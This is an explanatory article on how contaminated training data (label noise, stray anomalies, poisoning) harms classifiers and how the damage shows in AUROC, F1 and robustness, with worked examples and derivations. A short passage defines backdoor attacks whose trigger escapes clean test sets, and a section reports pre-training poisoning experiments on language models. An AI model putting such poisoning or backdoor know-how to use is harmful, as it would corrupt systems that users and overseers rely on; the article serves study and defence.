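# How a small share of bad training data affects classifiers, and how the damage shows in robustness and AUROC

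## What is a contaminated training set, and how is the damage measured?

A machine-learning classifier is a program that learns to sort inputs into categories from a collection of examples, called the training set. Any large training set includes some bad examples. An annotator may have chosen the wrong category, or the example may not belong in the set, perhaps because somebody planted it there. A training set that contains such examples is contaminated. The harm they do depends on the kind of bad example, how the classifier learns and how the experimenter measures the harm, so a reported figure is hard to interpret without all three.

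Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses a spam filter as an example. The filter gives every email a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the email is spam. Spam is the "positive" class, meaning the class the filter is meant to find. The operator sets a threshold, and every email that scores above it goes to the spam folder. If two emails score 0.99 and 0.51, a threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. A filter can therefore fail because it ranks emails badly, or because the threshold is set wrongly even though the ranking is good, and bad training data can cause either problem.

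The spam filter is a supervised classifier, which learns from labeled examples of both classes. Often engineers can't collect examples of what they want to detect, because it is rare or has not happened yet. They then fit a one-class detector to data they assume is normal, and the detector scores each new input by how unusual it is. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested eleven such detectors on sensor readings from a water-treatment testbed. Some score a reading by its distance from the nearest training readings, others by how badly a compressed model of normal operation reconstructs it. Nobody labels the training readings one by one. They are all treated as normal, so any attack recorded among them is in effect mislabeled.

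### Kinds of bad example

The mildest form of contamination is random label error. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) defines it as noise that flips each label with the same fixed probability, below one half, regardless of the input or its true class. Mistakes an annotator makes through inattention roughly fit this model.

Systematic label errors follow a pattern, which a classifier can learn as readily as any other. The errors may depend on the class, as when annotators mistake one category for another more often than the reverse. They may also depend on the individual input. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the standard medical example of a blurry X-ray, which is more likely to be mislabeled than a clear one.

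The technical names for these cases mean different things in different papers. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) calls errors on hard examples "noisy not at random". Diochnos calls them "noisy at random" and reserves "not at random" for errors that an adversary may choose. A comparison of two papers should therefore rely on their definitions rather than the abbreviations.

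Stray anomalies in the training data are the typical problem for one-class detectors. Ozbek and colleagues list some ordinary ways attack records can end up in an archive of normal operation without anyone intending it: a missing label, a time window that does not line up with the event, or a careless merger of two exports.

Poisoning is contamination chosen by someone who wants to change the trained model. Diochnos distinguishes it from noise, where chance determines which examples are open to corruption, because a poisoner chooses which examples to corrupt, up to a limit. Ozbek and colleagues use the word "poisoning" more loosely, keeping it for continuity with earlier literature although one of their procedures just inserts attack records at random.

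### The mixture model

Statisticians describe all this with a formula that goes back to Peter Huber's work of 1964:

P_ε = (1 − ε)P + εQ

P is the distribution of clean examples. Q is the distribution of bad examples, and it can take any form. The contamination rate ε, between 0 and 1, is the share of bad examples. The training set is drawn from the mixture P_ε.

*Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) explains the formula as a procedure in which each example gets its own toss of a coin that comes up "bad" with probability ε. The example is drawn from Q if the coin comes up bad and from P otherwise. With 10,000 examples and ε = 0.05, this gives 500 bad examples on average, with a standard deviation of about 22. Experimenters often fix the number at exactly 500 instead, which rarely makes much difference. For prediction intervals,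 *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026) finds that fixing the number removes the random fluctuation but does not change the terms that depend on contamination.

Each kind of contamination corresponds to a different choice of Q. With random label flips, Q consists of ordinary inputs with the wrong label. With stray anomalies, it consists of anomalies labeled "normal". In a poisoning attack, the attacker designs Q. Because Q is unrestricted, two training sets with the same ε can do very different amounts of harm.

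The formula with ε as the share of wrong labels is only an approximation if label errors are concentrated on hard inputs, because the correctly labelled remainder then contains too few hard inputs and no longer follows P. The model also leaves out an attacker who looks at the clean sample before choosing which examples to overwrite. *Error bounds of Median-of-means estimators with VC-dimension* (2024) treats this stronger threat separately as "strong contamination".

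### Ten per cent is sometimes nine

Suppose an experimenter has 1,000 clean examples and adds 100 bad ones. The injection budget p, the number of bad examples divided by the number of clean ones, is 10%. The training set now has 1,100 members, though, so the contamination rate is 100/1,100, or 9.09%. In general

ε = p / (1 + p)

and, in the other direction, p = ε / (1 − ε). A budget of 5% gives a rate of 4.76%, and a budget of 100% gives a rate of 50%.

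Papers use both conventions, sometimes side by side. *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection* (Chae, Wang and Qin, 2026) uses a final share of 5% in its main experiments on image-inspection detectors and a budget of 10% in some of its control experiments. It also compares its results with earlier ones whose "5%" was a budget, or 4.76% of the final set. In the water-treatment study, the axes labelled "contamination rate" show the budget. One of that study's procedures adds noise to existing records instead of inserting new ones, so 10% there means 10% of the final set. The software library behind nine of the study's detectors also has a setting called "contamination", which is unrelated to the number of bad records added and was fixed at 0.05 where it applied.

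The discrepancy is small at these levels but grows with the budget. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) reports that such studies typically cover a range of 0 to 20%. At a nominal 20%, the two conventions differ by more than three percentage points.

The share of bad data can depend on whether one counts whole images or parts of them. Chae and colleagues' detectors store small patches of images, and most patches in a defective image are flawless. A training set in which 5% of images are defective therefore has a much smaller share of bad patches.

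### The standard experiment

Experimenters usually measure the damage by training the same model twice. They first set aside a validation set, for choosing settings and the threshold, and a test set, for the final score. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, would reserve the word "test" for data that play no part in developing the model. The experimenters train one copy of the model on the clean training data, then contaminate only that data and train a second copy with the same settings. The damage is the difference between the two copies' scores on the same clean test set. If the score is the error rate, the increase estimates the excess risk, which is the extra expected loss on clean data caused by contamination.

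Chance affects the results through the split of the data, the choice of bad examples and the starting point of training, so experimenters repeat the comparison with several seeds, the numbers that start the random-number generator. Ozbek and colleagues tested eleven detectors with three seeds each. This took 33 clean runs and 396 contaminated ones, covering three ways of contaminating the data and four budgets (1%, 3%, 5% and 10%). For most detectors, the clean scores varied by less than 0.01 from seed to seed. The Local Outlier Factor, which compares how crowded the data are around a point and around its neighbours, had a mean clean score of 0.876 with a standard deviation of 0.021. A fall of 0.02 in its score would therefore be hard to tell from chance.

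The test set must not include the bad examples used in training, because the model has already learnt them as normal. Chae and colleagues therefore remove every injected image from the evaluation, and they repeat the procedure with three different selections of injected images. Removing these images changes the make-up of the test set, so the comparison model trained on clean data has to be tested on the same reduced set.

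The validation data need to be clean because they are used to set the threshold. If they include attack records labelled "normal", the threshold shifts to accommodate them, and it becomes impossible to tell whether a poor final score comes from a damaged model or a misplaced threshold. Clean validation data remove this ambiguity but make the test less realistic. As Ozbek and colleagues acknowledge, a fault in the training archive may well affect everything else drawn from it, so their figures could understate the damage.

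Contaminated test data are worse, since they corrupt the yardstick itself. Diochnos separates a model's risk, its error rate against the truth, from its disagreement rate, which is what an experimenter measures when some of the labels are faulty. Let r be the risk and let a share η of the test labels be flipped at random. The model then disagrees with a label either when it errs on a correctly labelled input or when it is right about a wrongly labelled one:

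disagreement = r(1 − η) + (1 − r)η

With η = 0.10, a perfect model appears to make 10% errors and a model that truly makes 5% appears to make 14%, so the gap between them shrinks from five points to four. The better model still ranks first in this benign case. Systematic errors may change the order, because a model that has learnt the annotators' mistakes from the training set is marked correct when it repeats them on the test set. Faulty test labels also distort a measured AUROC, the ranking measure defined below.

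This is not a remote worry. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection for image classification, and found that 11.1% had a wrong label by one human relabelling and 15.7% by another. Among the images that all 66 of his supervised classifiers got wrong, the share was 61% by the first relabelling. Much of what looked like the hard core of classifier failure was label failure. *TamilEOT* (2026), which concerns software that detects when a telephone speaker has finished talking, estimates that 97.1% of its test labels are correct. A model that scored much above 97.1% would be agreeing with the labellers' errors. (The estimate rests on 197 clips and one listener, and the best model reached only 86.13%, so the ceiling was not yet the problem.)

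### Measures at one threshold

Once the threshold is fixed, every test example falls into one of four groups. For the spam filter, a true positive is a spam email in the spam folder and a false negative is a spam email in the inbox. A false positive is a legitimate email in the spam folder, and a true negative is a legitimate email in the inbox. The counts of these groups are written TP, FN, FP and TN, and the usual measures are ratios of them.

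*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive, in which TP = 80, FN = 20, FP = 90 and TN = 810. In the last column below, the true and false positive rates are the same, but only 10 in 1,000 cases are positive.

| Measure | Formula | 100 positives | 10 positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 0.890 | 0.899 |
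| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| False-negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.471 | 0.075 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.593 | 0.137 |

Accuracy is the share of correct decisions, and it can be nearly useless when positives are rare. If 10 of 1,000 examples are positive, a rule that never flags anything has an accuracy of 0.990, but its false-negative rate, the share of positives it misses, is 1.

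F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are positive) and recall (the share of positives that the classifier flags). The formula leaves out true negatives, so a large number of easy negatives cannot inflate the score. But as the last row shows, F1 changes with the share of positives even when the classifier stays the same, so F1 scores from test sets with different shares of positives are not comparable.

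The false-negative rate does not have that weakness, but a detector can bring it to zero by flagging everything, so Ozbek and colleagues report it together with F1.

### Measures without a threshold

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well a classifier ranks examples. Google's *Classification* defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means that every positive scores higher than every negative, and random guessing would give 0.5.

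AUROC can be calculated by hand for a small test set. If three spam emails score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three legitimate ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are nine pairs of one spam and one legitimate email. Each pair counts as 1 if the spam email has the higher score, 0 if it has the lower, and one half if the scores are tied.

| | Legitimate, 0.6 | Legitimate, 0.3 | Legitimate, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
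| Spam, 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spam, 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spam, 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

The name AUROC refers to the area under a curve. To draw the curve, we go down the ranking from the highest score, stepping up by one third for each spam email and right by one third for each legitimate one. At each step right, the curve's height is the share of spam that outranks that legitimate email. The heights here are 2/3, 1 and 1, and the area under the curve is their average, again 8/9. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) proves the same equality for continuous scores, with an integral in place of the average.

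Average precision also uses the whole ranking. The *average_precision_score* function in the scikit-learn software library adds up the precision at each threshold, weighted by the gain in recall since the previous threshold. In the example, the three spam emails rank first, second and fourth, so precision at those positions is 1, 1 and 3/4. Recall rises by one third at each spam email, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3, or about 0.92.

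If we replace each legitimate email with ten that have the same score, the AUROC is still 8/9, because the proportion of correctly ordered pairs has not changed. But the third spam email now comes after ten legitimate ones, so precision at that point drops to 3/13 and the average precision falls to 0.74. When positives are rare, AUROC and average precision can give quite different impressions of the same model.

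### Two meanings of robustness

The word "robust" has two uses in this field. A learning method is more robust to contamination the less its score on clean test data changes when the training set is contaminated. A trained model is robust to altered inputs if it has low adversarial risk, which is the share of test inputs that some small change can cause it to misclassify. Diochnos separates the corresponding attacks by whether they happen during or after training.

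A spammer might get spam into the filter's training set under the label "legitimate", or might leave the training set alone and respell a few words until a message gets through. Clean training data does not protect against the second attack. Measuring robustness to contamination requires training at least two models and comparing them on unaltered inputs, while measuring adversarial risk requires only one model and a search for damaging alterations.

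In a backdoor attack, the attacker contaminates the training data so that the model misbehaves only when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, and later supplies inputs that contain it. A clean test set contains no triggers, so testing on it can show almost no damage even when the attack has worked.

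## How can a few bad examples change what a classifier learns?

Training adjusts a classifier's parameters, the numbers that determine its decisions, to minimize its average loss on the training set. The loss measures how wrong the classifier is on one example. Bad examples count in that average like any others, so they shift the parameters even when good examples vastly outnumber them.

### Two bell curves

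Suppose a classifier has to separate two equally common classes using a single measurement. The negative class follows a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, written N(−1,1), and the positive class follows N(+1,1). The classifier takes the mean of each class in its training set and assigns a new example to the class with the nearer mean, so its boundary lies halfway between the two means. With plenty of clean data, the boundary is at 0 and accuracy is 84.1%, which is the highest any rule can reach because the two curves overlap.

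Now replace a fraction ε of the positive class's training examples with stray points at −10, still labelled positive. The mean of the positive class becomes

(1 − ε)(1) + ε(−10) = 1 − 11ε

and the boundary moves to the midpoint between this and −1, which is −5.5ε. (Here ε is a share of the positive class. The contamination rate of the whole training set is half as large.) On clean test data the results are as follows.

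| Bad share of positive class | Boundary | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 1% | −0.055 | 17.2% | 14.6% | 84.1% |
| 5% | −0.275 | 23.4% | 10.1% | 83.2% |
| 10% | −0.55 | 32.6% | 6.1% | 80.7% |
| 15% | −0.825 | 43.1% | 3.4% | 76.8% |

The bad examples are labeled positive, but the extra errors are all on negatives. With 10% bad examples, the classifier flags almost a third of negatives, though it also finds more of the positives than before. Accuracy averages the two classes, so the gain on positives offsets much of the loss on negatives, and with 1% bad examples it offsets nearly all of it.

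The position of the bad examples matters as much as their number. If they were ordinary negative examples with the wrong label, their mean would be −1 instead of −10, and the boundary would move only to −ε. At 10% contamination, that shift would lower accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points, while the stray examples at −10 lower it by 3.5 percentage points, roughly thirty times as much.

### Why the damage grows with the square of ε

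In the table, doubling the contamination from 5% to 10% nearly quadruples the loss of accuracy, from 0.9 points to 3.5. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) give a short proof that this pattern is normal when the training loss is smooth and has a well-determined minimum.

Write θ for the parameters, L_P(θ) for the average loss on clean examples and L_Q(θ) for the average loss on bad ones. Training on the mixture minimises

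(1 − ε)L_P(θ) + εL_Q(θ)

The clean solution θ₀ is the point where L_P is smallest. The slope of L_P is zero there, so the mixture's slope comes only from the bad examples and equals εg, where g is the slope of their average loss at θ₀. The vector g measures how strongly, and in which direction, the bad examples pull on a model that has already learnt the clean data.

As the parameters give way to this pull, the clean examples begin to resist. The matrix H, the curvature of the clean loss at θ₀, measures how quickly the resistance builds up in each direction. It is large where many clean examples pin a parameter down and small where few do. Training comes to rest where pull and resistance cancel, at εg + H(θ − θ₀) = 0, or

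θ − θ₀ = −εH⁻¹g

up to terms of order ε². The parameters therefore move in proportion to ε.

The last step concerns the risk R, the expected loss on clean test data. If θ₀ also minimises R, then R is flat at that point, like the bottom of a bowl, and a small step away from the bottom raises it only by the square of the step. With G for the curvature of R,

excess risk ≈ ½(θ − θ₀)ᵀG(θ − θ₀) = (ε²/2) gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g

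In the two-bell-curve example, the class mean minimises half the squared distance to the training examples. A point at −10 has a pull g of 11, and the curvature H is 1, so the mean moves by −11ε and the boundary by half of that, as before. For the error rate, G is the height of the bell curve one standard deviation from its centre, about 0.242. The formula predicts a loss of ½ × 0.242 × (5.5ε)², or about 3.66ε². The predicted loss is 0.9 points at ε = 5% and 3.7 at ε = 10%, close to the exact figures of 0.9 and 3.5.

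The small loss in the table depends on the assumption that θ₀ minimises the test risk. If an unlucky clean sample had already put the boundary at −0.3, bad examples amounting to 1% of the positive class would lower accuracy by 0.4 points, ten times more than in the table, because the test risk already slopes there. If the sample had put the boundary at +0.3, the same bad examples would raise accuracy by about 0.35 points. When such starting errors are equally likely in either direction, the linear gains and losses roughly cancel over many training runs, leaving the quadratic term. The linear effect of a systematic offset doesn't cancel, and Halder and colleagues point to stopping training before it reaches the minimum as one source of a linear term.

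### Examples far from the rest

The quadratic law describes what happens as ε shrinks while the bad examples stay where they are. It puts no limit on g.

Statisticians call the shift per unit of contamination the influence function. *Influence functions for Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2019) traces the idea to Frank Hampel's 1974 work and applies it to the family of classifiers that includes the midpoint rule above. In the example, bad points at position x move the boundary by (x − 1)/2 per unit of ε. The influence is zero at x = +1 and grows without limit as x moves away in either direction. Placing one in a thousand positive training examples at −1,099 moves the boundary as far as placing 10% of them at −10.

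According to *The Statistical Compass* (2026), a bounded influence function suggests that an estimate will withstand a little contamination, while an unbounded one shows that the estimate is sensitive to extreme observations. The median's influence function is bounded. If the classifier used the median of each class instead of the mean, replacing 10% of the positive class would move the boundary to about −0.07, whether the bad points were at −10 or −1,099, and accuracy would still be 84.1%.

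Whether a single example's influence is bounded depends on the loss and the inputs. With squared loss, an example's influence grows with the distance between its label and the prediction. Logistic regression multiplies the error in the predicted probability by the input, so an example's influence can be large even though the error can't exceed 1. In practice, influence stays bounded largely because pixel values have fixed ranges and features are rescaled.

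The approximation also breaks down for larger shifts. When stray points at −10 make up 2/11 of the positive class, about 18.2%, they pull its mean down to −1, the same as the negative mean. Accuracy is 73.9% just below that share and drops to 26.1% just above it, because the positive mean is then lower than the negative mean and the nearest-mean rule swaps the labels on the two sides of the boundary. The early part of the curve is gradual and shows no sign of this drop. With the bad points at −1,099, the same reversal happens at 0.18%.

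### Power laws in language-model training

Halder and colleagues proved the quadratic law to explain why their measurements did not follow it. They trained language models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text, adding bad text at controlled rates. The bad text was either gibberish made of random bytes or text that switched from English into French. They measured the amount added as a share of all tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads) in the final mix. They compared each contaminated model with a clean one of the same size, trained on the same schedule.

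The measure was perplexity on clean text, not classification accuracy. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity responds to every change in the predicted probabilities, whereas accuracy changes only when the predicted class changes, so an exponent measured for perplexity may not hold for accuracy.

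The relative rise in perplexity was roughly Cε^a, where ε is the contamination level. The exponent a was not a whole number, and both C and a drifted during training and differed between model sizes. Under the quadratic law, a would be 2, so cutting contamination to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. The same cut would reduce the damage to a tenth if a were 1, and to about a third if a were 0.5. The benefit of cleaning an already fairly clean data set therefore depends on a.

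Smooth losses with a well-determined minimum allow only whole-number powers, so one of the assumptions must fail. The explanation that Halder and colleagues offer is heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are rare but not negligible. In their model the chance that a value exceeds t is t^(−q). With q = 2, one value in a hundred exceeds 10 and one in ten thousand exceeds 100. Such values carry real information, and a learner that caps them at some level τ loses part of it. The resulting error shrinks like τ^(−(q−1)) as the cap rises. But a higher cap also gives the bad examples more pull, in proportion to ετ. The two errors balance when τ is about ε^(−1/q), at which point each is of order ε^(1−1/q), and squaring gives an excess risk of order

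ε^(2 − 2/q)

The exponent is 1 for q = 2 and 1.5 for q = 4, and it approaches 2 only as the tails become very thin. It can be fractional because the best cap depends on the amount of contamination.

This calculation assumes many training examples per parameter. The exponent changes if there are only a few per parameter, however large the total. Each example in the model affects one parameter. With ample data, every parameter receives a few bad examples among many good ones, shifts by about ετ, and adds about (ετ)² to the risk. With sparse data, most parameters receive no bad examples. The few that receive one have too little clean data to outweigh it and shift by about τ. More contamination then increases the number of parameters that shift, while the size of each shift stays about the same, so for a fixed cap the damage is proportional to ε instead of ε². With the best cap, the exponent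 is q/(q + 2), or 0.5 for q = 2. Simulations of the model reproduced both exponents and a gradual crossover between them.

It is less certain how far this explains real language models. Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time acts as the cap, because a model learns some directions too slowly to finish. They also found signs of the required heavy tail in the curvature of one model with 168 million parameters. They present the link as a hypothesis and say that several of its assumptions lack experimental support. Another possible explanation is that the sum of a linear and a quadratic term, fitted over a limited range of ε, can look like a single power between 1 and 2. Halder and colleagues consider a linear term from unfinished training and conclude that it can't explain the exponents of their larger models. However, they warn against extending the fitted curves to arbitrarily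 small ε, where the sparse-data exponent might take over.

### Sparse regions, nearest neighbours and exact fits

Ordinary classifiers have sparse regions as well. A spam filter's training data may contain a particular word in only four emails, all legitimate, one of which is mislabelled as spam. The contamination rate for that word is 25%, even if only one email in a thousand is mislabelled overall. In the formula for the parameter shift, H is small in the direction corresponding to that word, so H⁻¹ is large.

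A bad example in such a region also supplies much of the curvature that limits its own effect on the classifier. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) studies the consequences for logistic regression. The ordinary influence estimate for removing an example divides the example's pull by the full curvature. But removing the example also removes its contribution to the curvature, leaving a fraction 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, or roughly the share of the curvature in its own direction that it provides. The estimate is therefore too small, and Rubinstein and Hopkins correct it by multiplying by 1/(1 − h). This raises the estimate by about 1% at a leverage of 0.01 and doubles it at 0.5.

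They compared the two estimates with actual refitting on five image, sound and email classification tasks, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. The ordinary estimate was typically too low, while the rescaled one stayed close to the refitted result. The gap was widest when there were few examples per parameter, and closed when there were many or when strong regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, added curvature. In another test, they labelled a picture of a car "truck" and added it to the training set. The ordinary estimate understated how much removing the mislabelled copy would change the model's prediction for that picture.

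Nearest-neighbour classifiers have no smooth optimum to begin with. The simplest version gives each new input the label of the closest training example, so a mislabelled example controls the whole region closer to it than to any other. If label errors strike at random with probability ε, then the nearest neighbour has a wrong label with probability ε too. A classifier with a clean error rate r ends up with an error rate of

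r + ε(1 − 2r)

The damage is linear. At r = 5% and ε = 5%, the error rate nearly doubles, to 9.5%.

Voting helps a great deal. If the classifier follows the majority of the five nearest neighbours, and all five would agree on clean data, at least three must be mislabelled to change the result. At ε = 5% this happens about 0.12% of the time. This calculation assumes the errors are scattered, but three mislabelled examples close together can still outvote the correct labels around them. Clustering does similar harm in nearest-neighbour detectors meant to be trained only on normal data, where anomalies in the training set can make one another look normal.

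A model that interpolates, meaning that it fits every training example exactly, reproduces the wrong label at each mislabelled input, however many good examples surround it. Large neural networks can often interpolate with many different parameter settings, so the training loss has flat directions and H has no inverse. The derivation of the quadratic law then fails at its second step. The damage to accuracy depends on how far the error extends around each mislabelled input, which varies with the kind of model, so accuracy doesn't necessarily collapse.

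### Do influence estimates predict retraining?

If the formula −εH⁻¹g held for neural networks, an engineer could use it to estimate what a bad example did without training the model again. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it into deep learning in 2017. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual estimate combines three quantities: the slope of the loss on a training example, the inverse curvature, and the slope of the loss on the test example of interest. Dividing the result by the number of training examples predicts how much the test loss would rise if that training example were absent. The theory assumes that the model is at a true minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there, but neural networks usually meet neither condition.

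Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, tested the formula in the most favourable case, a model that meets its assumptions. They used logistic regression on small pictures of clothing, where the optimum is unique and they could compute the curvature accurately. They increased the weight of individual training examples, found the new optimum, and compared the true ranking of the examples' effects with the predicted one. The rankings agreed less and less as the added weight grew, so even when the assumptions hold, the formula is only reliable for small changes.

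*IMU* (2025) cites a broad early study of deep networks by Basu and colleagues, which found that the estimates often failed to match retraining and that their accuracy depended on the network's depth, width and regularisation. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) names two main causes. The formula assumes the trained network has reached an optimum, which it generally hasn't, and it describes retraining from the old parameters instead of from scratch. Predictions for groups of examples have a further problem because they only add up the individual effects.

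These failures could mean that small changes in the data have no predictable effect on a deep network, or only that H⁻¹g is a poor way to calculate the effect. To find out which, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, worked backwards through every training step and computed exactly how the final loss responds to a tiny change in each example's weight. They tested the resulting predictions by removing a random 1% of the training data and retraining with the same random choices, and repeated this for many subsets. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

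This is good evidence that a deep network can respond smoothly to small random changes in its training data, though the predictions got worse as the removed share rose to 20%. The method requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to changes in the weights, and many standard procedures do not. It also takes three to five times as much compute as training for every test example. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this by measuring well-chosen combinations of test examples together.

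The comparison is a little unfair to the older methods, which try to predict the average behavior of retrained networks, not the result of a single run. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how much this matters by training networks on random halves of a data set, with many seeds for each half. On CIFAR-10, the variance between seeds was 3.43 times the variance due to the choice of data. By their formula for the effect of this noise, even a perfect prediction of the average would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with single runs and 0.77 with averages of five runs. For the language model GPT-2, the ratio was 0.39. A leading approximation of the influence function scored 0.464 there, and correcting for noise raises that only to about 0.48, so most of the shortfall must come from the approximation.

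The effect of one example is harder still to see. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), results from a small network trained on data about concrete varied so much that the predicted and measured effects of leaving out single examples were almost uncorrelated. They correlated clearly after averaging over many seeds. Seeing no change after adding one bad example and retraining once is therefore very weak evidence that the example has no effect.

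Even an accurate estimate of an example's influence doesn't show what the model learnt from it. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence with a certain grammatical construction, or every sentence supporting a certain fact, from the training data of GPT-2-type models. They trained again without those sentences to confirm that the original models had learnt the construction or fact from them, then checked whether influence estimates for the original models gave those sentences high scores. On average the highest-scoring examples were relevant, but many did not contain the construction or fact.

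Most of these tests also remove ordinary examples chosen at random, which is a mild change. Contamination adds examples that may be far from the rest or in regions with little clean data, and an attacker can choose them for those properties. The mislabelled car of Rubinstein and Hopkins is closer to that situation, and there the standard estimate of the damage was too low.

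## What does AUROC reveal about contamination, and what does it hide?

Contamination can lower a measured AUROC because wrong labels in the test set make a good ranking look worse than it is, or because bad training examples damage the ranking itself. AUROC also misses a good deal because it ignores the decision threshold and weights every positive-negative pair equally.

### Mixed-up labels pull AUROC towards one half

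Suppose a share α of the examples labelled positive are really negative, and a share β of those labelled negative are really positive. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2023) considers pairs made up of one example labelled positive and one labelled negative, and sorts them into four kinds. Let A be the classifier's true AUROC. The last column uses A = 0.95 and α = β = 5%.

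| True classes (labelled positive, labelled negative) | Share of pairs | Chance that the labelled positive scores higher | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive, negative | (1 − α)(1 − β) | A | 0.857 |
| positive, positive | (1 − α)β | ½ | 0.024 |
| negative, negative | α(1 − β) | ½ | 0.024 |
| negative, positive | αβ | 1 − A | 0.000 |

Two random examples of the same class are equally likely to come in either order, hence the halves. Adding up the four kinds gives

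AUC_corrupted = (1 − α − β)AUC_clean + (α + β)/2

and in the example 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.05 = 0.905. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, had proved the same formula by a different route. An equivalent form is easier to remember:

AUC_corrupted − ½ = (1 − α − β)(AUC_clean − ½)

Label contamination multiplies the classifier's margin over the chance AUROC of 0.5 by 1 − α − β, which here reduces it from 0.45 to 0.405. Even a perfect classifier would have an AUROC of only 0.95 on these labels.

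The shares α and β depend on how common each class is, as well as on how often annotators make mistakes. If the classes are equally common and annotators flip 5% of labels at random, then α and β are both 5%. If only 1% of 10,000 examples are positive, the same error rate leaves 95 positives correctly labeled and adds 495 negatives to them, so α is 495/590, or 84%, while β is about 0.05%. The factor 1 − α − β drops to 0.16, and a classifier with a true AUROC of 0.95 has a measured AUROC of 0.57. AUROC's reputation for coping well with rare positives is deserved only when the labels are clean.

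### When the errors depend on the example

The formula assumes that, within each true class, every example is equally likely to be mislabelled. The six emails used earlier to calculate AUROC by hand show what can happen when this assumption fails. The spam emails scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the legitimate ones scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the AUROC was 8/9. If an annotator mislabels one email of each class, so that α = β = 1/3, the formula gives an AUROC of 17/27, or about 0.63. This is the average over the nine possible choices of the two emails, but the individual results vary widely. The measured AUROC rises to 1 if the annotator mislabels the two hardest emails, the spam at 0.4 and the legitimate one at 0.6, and falls to 1/3 if the annotator mislabels the two easiest, the spam at 0.9 and the legitimate one at 0.1.

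The first case is the more worrying one in practice, since annotators and classifiers tend to find the same examples hard.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) points out that random labelling errors don't change how methods for scoring a language model's uncertainty about its answers are expected to rank. If the errors are independent of the scores, every method's AUROC moves towards 0.5, but their expected order stays the same. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found that the errors in this task were far from random. Researchers usually rely on an automatic checker to label answers as right or wrong, and the checkers disagree. When Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the checker that gave each method its best result, a method based on perplexity reached the top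 three on 44% of the question-answering data sets, up from 12.5% with a reference that averaged several checkers. For a method that used the length of the answer as the uncertainty score, the share rose from 31% to 56%.

If the errors are random and their rates are known, an experimenter can reverse the formula to recover the clean AUROC. A measured 0.905 with α = β = 5% gives (0.905 − 0.05)/0.9 = 0.95. The correction is wrong if the rates are wrong, and assuming 10% instead of 5% would give an impossible 1.006. Menon and colleagues show how to estimate the rates from the noisy data alone, provided that some inputs belong to each class with certainty. If annotators miss 10% of positives, even the most obvious positive is labeled correctly only 90% of the time, so the highest probability a well-fitted model assigns is 0.9 rather than 1. The method needs a flexible model, because a rigid one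 may output probabilities near 1 regardless of the noise.

### Training on noisy labels can still find the right ranking

The same formula implies that, as long as α + β is below 1, a higher AUROC on the noisy labels always means a higher AUROC on the clean ones. The ranking that maximises one therefore maximises the other, and finding it in training doesn't require knowing α or β.

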